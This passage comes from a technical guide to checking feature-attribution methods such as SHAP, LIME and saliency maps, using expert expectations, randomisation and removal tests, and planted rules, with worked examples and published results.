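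An analyst can check whether the agreement is specific to each customer by shuffling the pairs, so that the expectations for one customer are compared with the attributions for another. Suppose the average overlap is 2.0 for the correct pairs and 1.9 for the shuffled ones. Nearly all the agreement then reflects general knowledge about lending, and the test shows very little about whether an explanation fits the customer who receives it. Choosing more varied customers helps. If one expert's mistaken belief affects every case, adding customers will not correct it, which is a reason to recruit several experts.

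Comparison with a simple baseline shows whether a more elaborate method adds anything. Suppose the average overlap is 2.6 for leave-one-out, the baseline, and 2.8 for KernelSHAP. If the difference per customer has a standard deviation of 1 across 30 independent customers, the average difference has a standard error of 0.18. KernelSHAP's lead of 0.2 could easily be luck, although both methods are far above chance.

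### Expert ratings in medicine

*Temporal Fusion Nexus* (Kumar, Rauch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this design than most medical studies. Its model predicts three outcomes after a kidney transplant: loss of the transplanted kidney, rejection and death. A clinician with more than 20 years of experience independently rated each input feature's relevance to each outcome from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between these ratings and the features' average absolute SHAP values was 0.62 for loss of the kidney, 0.54 for rejection and 0.42 for death.

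The study has no random or simple baseline, but the chance level is easy to estimate. For random rankings of the model's 26 features, the correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2, so random rankings would usually give a correlation between −0.4 and 0.4. The result for loss of the kidney is well outside that range, while the result for death is only just outside it.

The researchers suggest that agreement was weakest for death because death has many causes and their data mostly describe the kidneys. That may be right, but one clinician's ratings can't rule out a fault in the model or a mistake by the clinician. They acknowledge the limits of having one rater. The study also compares averages over all patients, so it doesn't test individual patients' explanations or whether the signs are right.

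*Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) reports a more impressive number from a weaker test. Its model helps recognise APDS, a rare immune disorder, from findings in patients' records. Expert reviewers judged that 18 of the 20 features with the largest positive attributions fitted the disease, but they apparently didn't judge any control features. If they would have accepted 80 per cent of all the findings in the records, they would accept 18 or more of a random set of 20 about one time in five.

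The two exceptions are more informative than the 18 matches. One was tetanus, which none of the patients had. It appeared in the records only because they listed tetanus vaccinations, so the surprising feature revealed a problem in the data. The other was *rhonchi*, a rattling sound in the lungs. Only after seeing the result did the reviewers link it to the chest infections that many APDS patients get. Their explanation is reasonable, but if they had written down their expectations in advance, rhonchi would probably have counted as a mismatch.

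### Agreement with words that people marked

For models that read text, researchers can collect expectations in advance by asking people to mark the words that justify an answer. The e-SNLI dataset contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Three people marked the important words in each pair.

Suppose a pair has 20 words, of which people marked four. A method ranks the marked words 1st, 2nd, 4th and 10th. Researchers can measure the agreement in several ways:

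- *Precision* compares the method's top four words with the four marked words. Three match, so the score is 0.75. A random ranking would average 0.2.
- *Intersection over union*, which *ICE* (2026) applies to the top 20 per cent of words, divides the words on both lists by the words on either list. Here that is 3/5, or 0.6.
- The *area under the precision–recall curve* uses the whole ranking. A common way to calculate it is to take the precision at each marked word and average the results. The four precisions are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.4, so the score is 0.79. A random ranking of these 20 words would average about 0.31.

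The scores aren't interchangeable, because each has its own chance level. The preferred score in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) is the area under the curve, because people mark so few of the words. The paper also averages agreement separately for each demographic group, which can reveal a problem that an overall average hides.

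Delaunay measured precision on e-SNLI, counting a word as marked if at least two of the three people chose it. The table shows the results for the smallest model in the audit.

| Ranking | Multiple-choice questions | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.583 |
| LIME | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Random | 0.216 | 0.221 |

All three methods score far above the random ranking, so they find words that people consider important. The differences between them are much less certain, because the audit covered only 100 inputs for this model, drawn from e-SNLI and a set of medical notes, and reports no error margins.

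Leave-one-out is first in both columns, but it may not describe the model best. When Delaunay deleted the top-ranked words from the e-SNLI multiple-choice questions, the probability of the model's answer fell by 0.66 on average with KernelSHAP's ranking and 0.59 with leave-one-out's. Delaunay suggests that leave-one-out agrees better with people when one or two phrases are decisive, while Shapley methods spread the credit over more words. *ICE*, which tested several larger models on e-SNLI, detected no relationship between agreement with people and faithfulness at its sample size.

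These precision scores also exclude every input the model got wrong. This is reasonable for comparing methods, since a model that gives the wrong answer may have relied on the wrong words. But an analyst who wants to find the model's faults needs those inputs most.

### How to read a mismatch

A mismatch can come from the estimate, the value function, the model or the expert. A different test points to each:

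| Source | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Repeat the calculation with new random seeds | The sign or rank changes from run to run |
| Value function | Switch between marginal and conditional, or change the baseline | The surprising attribution disappears |
| Model | Change the feature in the input and run the model again | The output moves as the attribution suggests |
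| Expert | Examine the data and ask a second expert | The data contain the surprising pattern, or the second expert expected it |

A disagreement can have more than one source. Suppose an expert expects three children to lower a customer's loan, but the conditional Shapley value is +500 dollars. Ten runs with new seeds all give values between 470 and 530, so the estimate is stable. Changing the number of children from three to none reduces the loan by only 20 dollars. With a marginal value function, the attribution falls to 15 dollars. The 500 dollars therefore came mostly from what the number of children indicates about other features. Perhaps customers with children tend to be older and earn more. Having children directly raises the loan very little, and the expert was thinking of a direct effect, which the conditional attribution doesn't measure.

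Changing one feature can be misleading when features interact, as fever and cough do in the sickness score, so the analyst should repeat the change with the other features set to values from several background rows.

Checking the data often means asking the people who collected it. When a SHAP chart showed that a feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, was making a hospital model's predictions worse, Lundberg and colleagues got data directly from the laboratory that treats such disorders to find out why. They also found that the model used the time of day, which an expert could easily have listed as irrelevant, mainly to detect when the hospital scheduled certain operations.

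### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known mismatch in medicine between a model and domain knowledge comes from the mid-1990s, when a research project trained several models to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of death. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. One model, made of readable rules, learned that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk.

Almost any doctor would have written down the opposite of this rule. But according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, when the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule, they thought it over and said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

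In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a new model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so anyone can read the contribution of asthma directly, and it was again negative. The surprising effect was therefore in the model. Nobody had to sample coalitions or fill in absent features to obtain the number, which rules out two of the four possible sources of the mismatch.

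The doctors were also right that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous for a patient who doesn't get intensive treatment. But the model had learned how often patients died after the treatment they actually received. An attribution that showed asthma raising the predicted risk would have satisfied the doctors but misdescribed the model, and doctors who relied on the model might then have sent patients with asthma home.

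Whether such a model needs correcting depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The repair is simple because the asthma term is separate, so an expert can delete it or make it positive. An analyst can ask experts for two predictions about each feature, one about its real effect and one about the pattern probably in the records. A doctor who knows about the intensive care might give asthma a different sign in each prediction.

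The model contained other surprises. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommended further investigation before changing the model. The data contained no patients with recorded heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, apparently because the records coded normal rates as zero, so the model's heart rate curve was flat in that range.

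The curve for age had a jump at 86 and a drop above 100. The drop was probably overfitting, since very few patients were that old. The jump was harder to explain. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the model may have learned a random fluctuation. Caruana and colleagues suggest retraining the model on a different sample to see whether the jump persists. If it disappears, the original model had learned noise, though the curve still described that model correctly.

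### Selective reporting

Agreement with experts loses value if an analyst tries several explanations and reports only the one that agrees best. A random ranking has a 7.3 per cent chance of matching at least three of the expert's five features. With ten independent random rankings, the chance that at least one matches that many is 1 − 0.927^10, or about 53 per cent. Different settings of the same method are not independent, so the chance would usually be lower, but trying more settings still raises it.

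Selecting a method by its agreement with an expert also favours explanations that hide the model's faults. Suppose the model relies on three of the expert's five features and on two that the expert didn't expect. An accurate list of the model's top five features scores 3 out of 5, so any method that scores 5 must be wrong about the model. A program that copied the expert's list would score 5 without running the model. In the pneumonia project, a method that left asthma out of its short list of features would have looked more sensible to doctors than one that correctly included it.

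An analyst who wants a particular explanation can also keep the explanation method and change the model. Many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features, so the analyst can search for an accurate model that provides that explanation. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) compares this with *p-hacking*, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and publish only those with a significant result.

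Sharma and colleagues tested how easy this is on 23 datasets. For each, they trained a standard random forest and found its most important feature according to SHAP. They then used automated software to search for other models for an hour, and counted how many of the more accurate ones no longer ranked that feature in the top three. On about a third of the datasets, they found no such model. On a similar share, almost every more accurate model ranked the feature outside the top three. On a heart-disease dataset, several of the more accurate models reversed the direction of height's effect.

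When the software searched for accuracy and the desired explanation together, it took six minutes on average to find a suitable model for the datasets where this was possible. Datasets whose features carried overlapping information were the most open to manipulation, because a model can then replace one feature with another and lose little accuracy.

All the attributions in such a search can be correct, since each describes a different model. But it is misleading to claim that height, for example, has a negative effect on heart disease when equally accurate models show the opposite. Anyone making such a claim should report how many models they tried and how the attribution varied among the accurate ones.

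For a single model already in use, the analyst can prevent most selective reporting by fixing the method, settings and scoring rules in advance, and by publishing the scores of every method, including the random ranking. If tuning is unavoidable, the analyst can tune on one half of the inputs and report results on the other half. The analyst should choose the method based on evidence about the model, such as agreement with exact Shapley values in cases small enough to enumerate. The analyst can then use the experts' expectations to decide which predictions to investigate.

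## Which further tests catch what these three checks miss?

An attribution can sum to the prediction, stay the same across repeated runs and satisfy an expert, yet still reveal little about the model. Three further kinds of test can detect this. Randomisation tests replace what a model has learned with random numbers and check whether the attribution changes. Removal tests remove the features the attribution ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. In tests with planted answers, the researcher sets the rule that decides the prediction, so the attribution can be compared with a known right answer.

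### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomisation tests. A *saliency map* is an attribution for an image, with one number per pixel. Some popular saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a tool that traces the outlines in a picture. An edge detector uses no model, so it can't explain one, however well the outlines match what people expect to see.

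A network's weights hold what it learned in training, so an explanation of the network should depend on them. The weight test checks this:

1. Calculate the attribution for an input.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and calculate the attribution again.
3. Continue one layer at a time until the whole network is random.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new attribution is to the original.

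In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network of the same design until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Suppose someone trains a model on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the attribution for a scan is the same as it was for a model trained on the real diagnoses, the attribution doesn't explain how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

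Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on a large photograph classifier and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. The maps from the plain gradient (the model's slope for each pixel) and GradCAM (which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer) changed substantially. *Guided backpropagation* produces sharper maps by discarding negative values as it calculates the gradient back through the network. It failed the test because its maps didn't change, however much of the network was random. In the test with shuffled labels, its maps did change, but they still gave positive credit to most of the digit.

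For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. A related method, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, shows why:

| Pixel | Brightness | Trained gradient | Attribution | Random gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.4 | −4 |
| B | 5 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

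Without signs, the attributions rank the pixels A, B, C for both networks, because brightness dominates the product. With signs, the order is A, C, B for the trained network and the reverse for the random one. In the experiments on photographs, the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients stayed well above zero when the researchers ignored signs, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An analyst should therefore test the attributions in the form that users will see, since a heat map that shows only absolute values may fail even if the signed numbers pass.

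Shapley values have the same weakness. In a linear model, each value is the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average, so a customer whose income is far from average will usually get a large attribution for income even if the weights are random.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT SHAP, a SHAP method for neural networks, was sensitive to random weights, as were the other methods that leave the gradients unmodified. KernelSHAP uses only the model's outputs, so testing it with random weights mostly detects software errors, such as an explainer that still holds an old copy of the model.

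A correct attribution method must pass this test, but passing doesn't show that the attributions are correct. A program that calculates correct Shapley values and then swaps the labels for income and debts would still pass, because its attributions change with the weights.

### Disputes over the weight test

A method can also fail because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A trained network should respond to the strokes, but an untrained one may too, so similar maps from the two don't prove that the method ignores the model.

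They designed tasks in which the trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. The trained network was right about 77 per cent of the time. In the example maps for this network, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for an untrained network highlighted both pictures, so guided backpropagation passed the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes more generally that a failure is specific to a particular combination of method, network and task.

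This defence of guided backpropagation is only partly convincing. It shows that the maps can depend on the model, but someone who explains ordinary photographs of a single object may still get a map that an untrained network could have produced. The evidence is also mostly example maps judged by eye, the practice that Adebayo and colleagues warned against. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that even a carefully designed weight test may be too easy to pass to separate guided backpropagation from the plain gradient, and they don't claim that guided backpropagation is better.

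Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a different objection, that the test rewards noise. Researchers often compare maps with the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + C)

where C is a small constant. Suppose both maps have a variance of 0.04 and C is 0.0009. Identical maps get a factor of 1. Two maps of unrelated random numbers have a covariance of zero, so their factor is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. Since a low similarity counts as success, a method that ignored the model and printed random numbers would get nearly the best possible score.

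They also argue that a faithful attribution should keep some of its structure when some of a network's layers are randomised. If the early layers discard the surface of a lake, no random weights in the later layers can make it affect the output. They kept the first 12 layers of an image network and randomised the rest, and the lake stayed irrelevant while the outlines of fish and hats stayed visible. In another network, where some connections bypass the randomised layer, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. The prediction had changed only partly, so a large change in the attribution would have been misleading.

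The result also depends on the similarity measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight test with two kinds of correlation, and one gave higher similarity than the other on the same maps. Developers can also design methods to pass these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two existing methods. With one, the outline of a bird largely disappeared when the weights were random, and with the other, the outline of a digit disappeared when the training labels were random.

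The weight test therefore works better as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank methods. To decide what counts as too similar, the analyst can train the same network twice from different random starting points and compare the two attributions. If the attribution from a network with fully random weights is as close to the original as the second trained network's attribution is, the method has failed for this task.

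### Removing the features that rank highest

Removal tests ask whether the features at the top of an attribution matter to the prediction. Most researchers use some version of these measures:

- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the model's output after removing the top features, usually averaged over several cut-offs, such as the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. A larger fall is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the fall when only the top features remain. A smaller fall is better.
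- The *deletion curve* tracks the output as features disappear one by one in order of attribution, and the *insertion curve* tracks it as they return to an empty input. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

For the three men who earned 5 dollars, the Shapley values rank the first man highest, then the second, then the third. Removing them in that order gives payments of 5, 4, 0 and 0 dollars. If an attribution wrongly put the second man first, the payments would be 5, 5, 0 and 0, and we could detect the mistake from the larger area.

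These measures use only the order of the features. Attributions of 50, −20 and −25 for the three men would get the same scores as the correct 3, 2 and 0, and they also sum to 5. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, describe a measure called *fidelity* that does use the amounts. It removes many sets of features of the same size, and correlates the total attribution of each set with the fall in output when that set is missing. For the three men, the fidelity is:

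| Number of men removed | Shapley values (3, 2, 0) | Leave-one-out (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Two | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Which method scores higher depends on how many men the test removes at once. In the first row, leave-one-out gets a perfect score because the test repeats the leave-one-out calculation. In the second row, the test removes the two best men together, which leave-one-out never does, and the Shapley values score higher.

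### When the method and the test share an assumption

This circularity affects many published comparisons. Kiourti and colleagues give the example of GreedyAS, an attribution method that searches for the features with the best score on a particular robustness measure. It therefore does well when researchers use that measure to compare methods.

Delaunay's audit of language models compares KernelSHAP applied to the model's probabilities with KernelSHAP applied to the log-odds. The log-odds version had significantly better comprehensiveness when Delaunay measured the fall in log-odds (adjusted p = 0.004), but there was no detectable difference when he measured the fall in probability (adjusted p = 0.606). Each version explains its own scale, so a fair comparison has to use the scale that matters to the user.

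A removal test can also be circular if it fills gaps the same way the attribution method did. LIME and KernelSHAP mask features to calculate attributions, and a removal test masks them again. Blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan makes the earlier classifier miss a tumour, so an attribution that credits those parts gets a high score from a test that also blacks them out.

Filling the gaps differently in the test is a partial remedy. Delaunay normally deleted words but also tried replacing them with a placeholder. On questions about pairs of sentences, this lowered KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness from 0.658 to 0.584 and raised a random ranking's from 0.195 to 0.297. The placeholder evidently disturbed the model even when it replaced unimportant words. KernelSHAP's lead over the random ranking shrank from 0.46 to 0.29 but remained large, so the way the test removed words does not explain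 the whole result.

Different removal measures can also favour different methods. These are Delaunay's results for the same multiple-choice questions, with deletion of words:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.790 |
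| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.746 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.493 |

LIME is best on the first measure, KernelSHAP on the next two and leave-one-out on the last. All three are far better than random, and that finding is more reliable than their ranking. Sarpong and Commey report the same problem more widely, with evaluations on identical benchmarks reaching incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

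Removal tests can rank methods in the opposite order from the weight test. Binder and colleagues replaced parts of photographs with blurred copies, in order of attribution. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than both when the weights were random. The two results are compatible because, if most predictions depend on the main object, any method that outlines the object will do well in a removal test, even if its output doesn't depend on the model. A plain edge detector might also score well, so it would make a useful control.

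### Retraining after removal

One way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to retrain the model on data with the features missing. The best-known version is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The analyst ranks the pixels of every image, replaces the top 10 per cent, for example, with a constant, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the attribution found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than after removing random pixels. Hooker and colleagues, who introduced ROAR in 2019, reported that many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

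The new model has been trained on inputs with missing features, but it isn't the model the analyst wanted to explain. In the earlier example, the model returns its first feature, and the second feature is an exact copy of the first. The marginal Shapley values, 1 and 0, correctly describe that model. If the first feature is removed, a retrained model uses the second and stays just as accurate, so ROAR would suggest that the first feature was unimportant. ROAR measures whether the data contain a substitute for the removed features.

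The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the correct label. If an attribution highlights the strokes of a handwritten 3, blanking them out leaves a gap in the shape of a 3, which the new model can learn to recognize. Retraining also takes considerable computation. Comparing four methods at five levels of removal requires 20 training runs, or 100 if the analyst runs each one five times to measure random variation. Sridhar and colleagues add that retraining is impossible for someone who can only query a model through a company's interface.

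*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) avoids masking by comparing real inputs. Suppose the bank's software explains one approval with "income above 60,000 dollars". If 180 of the 200 customers who fit that description also got approval, the explanation has a *sufficiency* of 0.9. This is a different measure from the removal measure of the same name. The score depends on which customers the bank has, so it needs to be recalculated when the population changes.

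This works well for explanations in the form of rules. For numerical attributions, it is unclear when one customer's numbers apply to another customer, so Dasgupta and colleagues use another measure for SHAP, the share of inputs with the same explanation that also get the same prediction. SHAP scores perfectly, but only because of local accuracy, which the sum check already covers. If two customers have the same base value and the same attributions, their predictions must be equal.

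### Planted rules

None of these tests compares an attribution with a known correct answer. Delaunay created cases with known answers by planting rules in the instructions to language models that sort patients by urgency. Each case used a routine medical note that the model would normally rate as non-urgent. Under the planted rule, the model had to treat the note as an emergency if it contained a code word unrelated to medicine, such as "velvet". When the rule used a single word, deleting it typically cut the probability of an emergency from about 0.98 to below 0.01, so there was little doubt about which word mattered.

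There were 86 cases with six kinds of rule. The table shows the share of code words that each method put at the top of its ranking:

| Rule for an emergency | Cases | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One code word, in capitals | 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One code word, with a decoy in the note | 18 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
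| Both of two code words | 16 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Either of two code words | 16 | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Any of three code words | 12 | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 |

Leave-one-out does badly on the either-or rules for the same reason it gave the second of the three men no credit. If a note contains two code words and either one satisfies the rule, deleting one changes almost nothing. KernelSHAP finds both words because it also evaluates coalitions in which both are missing.

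A planted rule shows which words should matter only if the model follows it, so Delaunay scored only cases in which it did. The smallest model followed the rule in 34 per cent of evaluations, and the four larger ones in 88 to 97 per cent. The scores above cover 148 evaluations from four models, far fewer than the roughly 530 in which those models followed the rule, and many of the cases are close variants of one another. A perfect score here is good evidence that KernelSHAP can find a few decisive words, but it is not enough to estimate a precise error rate.

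### Saturation and either-or rules

Finding the right words doesn't reveal the rule that connects them. If two code words have equal roles, each gets half of the credit whether the model needs both or only one. The difference lies in their *interaction*:

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This is negative if either word is enough and positive if the model needs both. Delaunay averaged it over coalitions of the other leading words, a measure called the Shapley interaction index. The table shows how often the strongest interactions connected the planted words and had the right sign:

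| Rule | In probabilities | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two | 100% | 92.0% |

Delaunay attributes the failures on either-or rules to *saturation*. A probability can't exceed 1, so once one word has brought it close to 1, further evidence barely changes it. Log-odds have no such ceiling. Suppose a model behaves like this under the rule with three code words:

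| Code words present | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| One | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| Two | 0.998 | 6.2 |
| Three | 0.999 | 6.9 |

Adding the third word changes the interaction between the first two from −0.94 to −0.017 in probabilities and from −5.5 to −1.6 in log-odds. The interaction becomes about 55 times smaller in probabilities, where a small effect of an ordinary word can easily exceed it, but only about three times smaller in log-odds.

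Saturation explains the missed cases less fully under the rule with two words. With these numbers, the two words' interaction in probabilities would be about −0.94, close to the largest possible, yet the method missed 5 of 28 cases. Changing the scale also doesn't help an analyst who tests pairs only with every other word present. Under the rule with three words, that approach recovered 1 case in 28 on both scales, because removing two of the code words leaves the third to trigger the emergency.

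Log-odds exaggerate small changes when the probability is near zero. A change in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 is trivial, but it moves the log-odds by 0.7. This is probably why log-odds did slightly worse when the rule required both words, since the probability stays near zero until both are present.

An analyst has to choose a scale before interpreting the sign of an interaction. Suppose two words each add 8 to the log-odds, from a starting point of −4, and don't interact on that scale. The probability is 0.018 with neither word, 0.982 with one and almost exactly 1 with both. The interaction in probabilities is therefore −0.95, which makes the two independent pieces of evidence look like an either-or rule, where one word is enough.

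### Does success on planted cases carry over?

Delaunay's other planted test suggests caution. It uses 300 invented medical notes. Each has one or two sentences, called *clinical flags*, that justify the patient's level of urgency, for example by reporting dangerously low blood pressure. A third of the notes also contain an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a worried family.

For the smallest model, about 55 per cent of leave-one-out's top words fell inside the flags, compared with about 51 per cent for LIME, 48 per cent for KernelSHAP and 33 per cent for a random ranking. Leave-one-out had missed many code words under the either-or rules, so the best method on a planted test depends on what the researcher plants. As with the words that people marked, Delaunay attributes leave-one-out's lead here to the small number of decisive phrases, since most notes have only one or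 two flags.

The flags are also a weaker answer key than the code words, because Delaunay knows which sentences determine the correct urgency but not which words the model uses. A flag such as "The patient has been seizing continuously" includes several words that a good model wouldn't need, so a score of 55 per cent doesn't mean that the other 45 per cent of the top words were mistakes. The model also got only 64 per cent of the multiple-choice answers right. Delaunay left the wrong answers out of the scores, but the model may have reached some of the right ones without relying on the flags. All the methods did better than chance on the alarming sentences, which supplied 12 to 19 per cent of the top words, compared with about 25 per cent for a random ranking.

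Planted tests are also limited because the researcher knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on misleading signals in the training data, then tested whether explanations would reveal a signal that the user had no reason to suspect. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals such as a blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight. Some attributions also pointed to a misleading signal when the model didn't use it. The students who recognised the snow behind the wolves had an easier task, because snow is visible and easy to name.

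A planted test is most informative when it resembles the real problem. An analyst could copy the bank's training data, subtract 5,000 dollars from the loan of everyone who applied through one branch, and retrain the model. Changing the branch in a few inputs shows whether the model learned the rule. If it did, and the branch effect doesn't interact with other features, the expected attributions can be calculated. With a marginal value function and 10 per cent of the background customers using that branch, the branch should get an attribution of −5,000 + 500 = −4,500 dollars for a customer who used it, and +500 for anyone else. The test checks the amounts as well as the ranking, on data with the bank's own correlations and number of features. To make it harder, the analyst can plant an either-or rule, or a rule that applies only to a rare combination of features.

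The table compares these tests with the earlier ones, by the source of error that each can detect:

| Test | Software error | Too few coalitions | Unsuitable value function | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum check | Often | Only for methods that don't force the total | No | No |
| Repeated runs with new seeds | No | Yes, unless the important coalitions are rare | No | No |
| Features with no effect, or with equal roles | Often | Sometimes | No | No |
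| Full enumeration of a small case | Yes | Yes, for that case | No | No |
| Expectations written in advance | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Random weights or labels | If the software ignores the current model | No | No | No |
| Removal | If it changes the ranking | If it changes the ranking | Only if the test fills gaps differently | No |
| Removal and retraining | If it changes the ranking | If it changes the ranking | Not reliably | No |
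| Planted rule | Yes | If the rule is as hard to estimate as the real model | If the rule matches the user's question | Only shows whether a similar fault would be visible |
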